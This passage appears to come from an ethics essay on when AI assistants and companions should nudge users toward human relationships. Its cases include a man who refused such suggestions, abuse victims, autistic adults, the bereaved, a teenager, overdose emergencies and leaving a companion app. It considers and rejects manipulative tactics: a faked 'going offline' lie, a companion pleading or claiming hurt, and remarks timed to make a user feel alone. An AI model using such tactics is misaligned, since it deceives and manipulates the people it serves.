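The developer should rule out deception before doing this calculation, because otherwise the assistant would need less evidence to justify a more effective lie. Suppose the assistant could double the expected benefit by pretending that it was about to go offline for the night, because more people would then ring a friend. The threshold would fall from 20% to 11%.

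The formula also leaves out the trust the assistant loses when people learn that it lies. Pretending to go offline would fail the publicity test regardless of what the formula includes.

Refusals also need separate treatment. Suppose the assistant makes its suggestion to the 1,700 people and only 500 accept, all of them among the 800 who would benefit. Of the 1,200 who refused, 300 would still benefit. That is 25%, which is above the threshold, so by this calculation, the assistant should suggest it to them again.

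Daniel's refusal is a decision about his own life as well as evidence about what would do him good. Counting a second suggestion as worse than the first, since people mind it more, would avoid this result but still treat his refusal only as evidence. The philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, fits better. In his example, Ann is exhausted and has to decide about an important investment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment that evening, though it isn't a reason for or against investing.

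Daniel's refusal can work in a similar way. It is a reason for the assistant not to act on its belief that he would enjoy the walking group, however confident it is. But his refusal doesn't exclude every reason to mention other people. It doesn't affect whether the assistant should tell him that his sister has asked for a lift to the hospital, or what the assistant should do if he is in danger.

### Abusive partners and hostile families

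Some users need to avoid the people closest to them. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that her partner gets angry when she sees her friends. Advising her to talk to him about how she feels could put her at risk, but contact with other people may be what she needs.

When a user's partner may be abusive, the assistant should encourage her to contact other people but be careful about whom it suggests. It can ask whom she feels safe talking to and tell her how to reach a domestic violence service. It shouldn't send messages unprompted or put reminders on a screen her partner might see.

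An instruction like Daniel's may also mean something different here. Xu and colleagues point out that someone under coercion may state a decision firmly, so agreement doesn't show that the decision is her own. If her account forbids any mention of friends, her partner may have written that instruction. The assistant can't tell from a settings page who wrote it, but it can give her information about help whenever she describes being afraid, whatever the settings are.

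A hostile family calls for similar care. If a man's parents threw him out for being gay, the assistant shouldn't treat reconciliation as the goal, since he may have thought about it for twenty years. The assistant can encourage his friendships instead, and if he decides to write to his mother, it can help with the letter.

### Adults who would rather not have company

Suppose an autistic woman of 30 says she prefers talking to an AI because people exhaust her. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) says companion apps can give autistic people a safe place to practise conversation. It also cites early evidence that using the apps as a substitute for people may make it harder to return to human relationships.

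Practice is useful if she wants to talk to people more. If she doesn't, an assistant that treats every evening as practice assumes that she should. The sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other (the "double empathy problem"), so the difficulty may not lie mainly with her. If she asks for company, the assistant might suggest an online group devoted to something she loves, or other autistic people. If she doesn't, it should accept that she prefers AI company, because her diagnosis is no reason to doubt that the preference is her own.

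A contented recluse is a simpler case. Suppose a retired bookbinder has lived alone for thirty years, likes it, and talks to an AI about his work. The objective-list theory of wellbeing gives some reason to encourage him to see people, but not enough to justify a developer doing so repeatedly when he never asked for its advice. The assistant may offer once to tell him about local events, and should not raise the subject again if he isn't interested.

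When he becomes frail, the AI could ask who would notice if he fell. He presumably wants to be found, so this would help him with a goal he already has. He could arrange a daily phone call or buy an alarm without having to become sociable.

### A new bereavement

A woman whose husband died ten days ago talks to her AI assistant until three in the morning. A detector might well flag her, but her behaviour is hardly surprising.

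*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes the *dual process model*, a theory of grief in which people who are coping well move back and forth between facing their loss and attending to the rest of life, including new relationships. A night spent talking about her husband may therefore be part of coping, and an assistant that kept steering her toward company could interfere with that. Xu and colleagues likewise warn against offering comfort before acknowledging what someone is going through.

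The assistant should listen first. People are probably offering to help in these early weeks, and the assistant can help her accept, for instance by drafting a reply to a neighbour who wants to bring dinner. It shouldn't draw lasting conclusions from how she behaves now. If she mentions in six months that everyone has stopped ringing, the assistant could naturally ask whom she misses.

### A 14-year-old

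The developer has reason to encourage a 14-year-old to connect with other people even when nothing seems wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that thousands of ordinary conversations with an AI can shape a child's idea of what a relationship is before she can question it. No single conversation would reveal this effect, so the system has to take her age into account from the start. Many children could be affected, given an estimate cited by Knox and colleagues that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025.

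The assistant can ask about her friends and help her work out what to say to one she has fallen out with. She shouldn't be able to switch this off completely, but what she says about people should affect whom it suggests she contact. It shouldn't assume that she is fine because she gets a lot of messages, given how badly the models in the Instagram study predicted whether adolescents felt supported.

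An AI assistant shouldn't tell a minor's parents what she has said just because she seems lonely. If she has confided that she is gay and her parents are hostile to gay people, she could lose her home if the assistant tells them. Serious danger may justify alerting an adult, but the assistant should tell her that it is doing so, and should choose someone other than her parents if they are the danger.

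### Immediate danger

When someone may die, the assistant should act on much weaker evidence. Suppose a man says he has taken an overdose. If responding to a real overdose does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the assistant should act when the chance that he has taken one is above 1%.

Xu and colleagues say that the typical failure here is delay, because a system that soothes the user may keep him from seeking help. The assistant should drop the previous topic, tell him plainly that this is an emergency and give him the number to call. It can also ask whether somebody nearby could come and stay with him. If he says no, it should ask again, because his refusal counts for less than Daniel's.

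If the product can alert emergency services or a contact he named in advance, doing so without his consent may be right. Contacting a relative found in his emails would be riskier, because that person might be asleep or might be the reason for his distress. Although a lie that saved his life would be easy to forgive, the ban on deception can still apply here, because an assistant will hardly ever know that only a lie would work.

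An AI system shouldn't respond with this urgency to every user with a serious condition. Xu and colleagues distinguish an emergency from a lasting burden such as chronic pain or disability. Someone who has lived with chronic pain for ten years doesn't want a helpline number each time she mentions it.

### Ending a relationship with an AI

Some users decide to leave an AI companion, and others lose one when a company changes or closes its product. Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected Reddit posts about both and read roughly 800 closely. People who thought they could get the old companion back often became stuck in repeated attempts to restore it. Those who had chosen to leave showed a greater sense of closure. This doesn't prove that choosing the ending helps, because people who choose to leave may already have been ready to.

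Ending a roleplay with an AI can hurt even when the user chooses to end it. One man, married with children, had used an app to play a prince protected by a female knight. He deleted the app when he realised how much he was thinking about that world, and afterwards he felt empty.

When a user like him says goodbye, the companion should make leaving easy and explain exactly what deleting the account will erase. It shouldn't plead or claim to be hurt. It can also ask whether there is anyone he would like to talk to about it. He may not be ready to tell his wife, so the companion shouldn't assume she is the right person.

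Developers could also plan for the ending from the start. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed a cloud-shaped companion that is barely human and has a limited life, which the user knows about from the beginning. They also suggest using AI to practise skills for human relationships, and clearly marking role-play as fiction. These designs are illustrations, and the researchers haven't shown that they make endings easier.

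Knox and colleagues point to a gentler precedent in the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular in the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected Tamagotchis died, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved away. That kind of ending works for a character the user knows is invented. If someone believed their companion was conscious, a company that told them the companion had found happiness elsewhere would be deceiving them.

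A fixed lifespan also takes the companion away from people who are content with it, so adults should be able to decline the limit. That choice need not extend to children, but they still need warning before they lose a companion. When Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat, some users described it as "absolute hell". Poonsiriwong and colleagues support the ban but say that it added to the distress it was meant to prevent.

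### What the assistant may say to Daniel

Daniel is a competent adult who rings his sister every Sunday. If the assistant had never raised the subject, it could have told him once about something that might suit him and given a true reason. By March it had already suggested the lunch club, so it could properly do no more than ask whether he also wanted it to avoid mentioning his sister, and explain that it would still pass on her messages.

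After that, it should stop. It shouldn't suggest outings, time its remarks about his sister for when she is free, or ask questions meant to make him notice he is alone. It should stay as friendly as before, without presenting itself as a replacement for people. If he mentions that his sister rang, it can ask how she is. If he asks whether two hours a night is too much, it should answer honestly, including that there is little evidence about people like him.

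So the assistant doesn't tell him about the walking group, though he might have loved it. If an assistant with a billion users takes refusals seriously, many people will miss something good. Fewer would miss out if users could easily find and change their old instructions.

Daniel can reopen the matter himself by asking what people his age do at weekends, or by saying he wishes he saw more of his sister. If he says only that he is lonely, the assistant can ask what would help and let him decide whether the answer involves other people. The assistant also has a reason to speak if his sister writes to ask for a lift, but it should pass on the request as hers, without adding that the outing would do him good.

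A marked change in his life would justify one question from the assistant. If he stopped ringing his sister and said that nobody would want to hear from him, the assistant could ask what had happened and offer to help him write to her. If he were in danger, it should speak up at once. But longer conversations, a higher score from a loneliness detector or a new company policy wouldn't justify asking.

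It is less clear whether the passage of time should count as a new reason to ask. The assistant could have asked him in March for permission to check once a year whether he still wanted the rule. If he agreed, it may ask again next March, and if he didn't, it should wait for him to raise the subject. Either way, if he refused again, the assistant would need a new reason before bringing it up.
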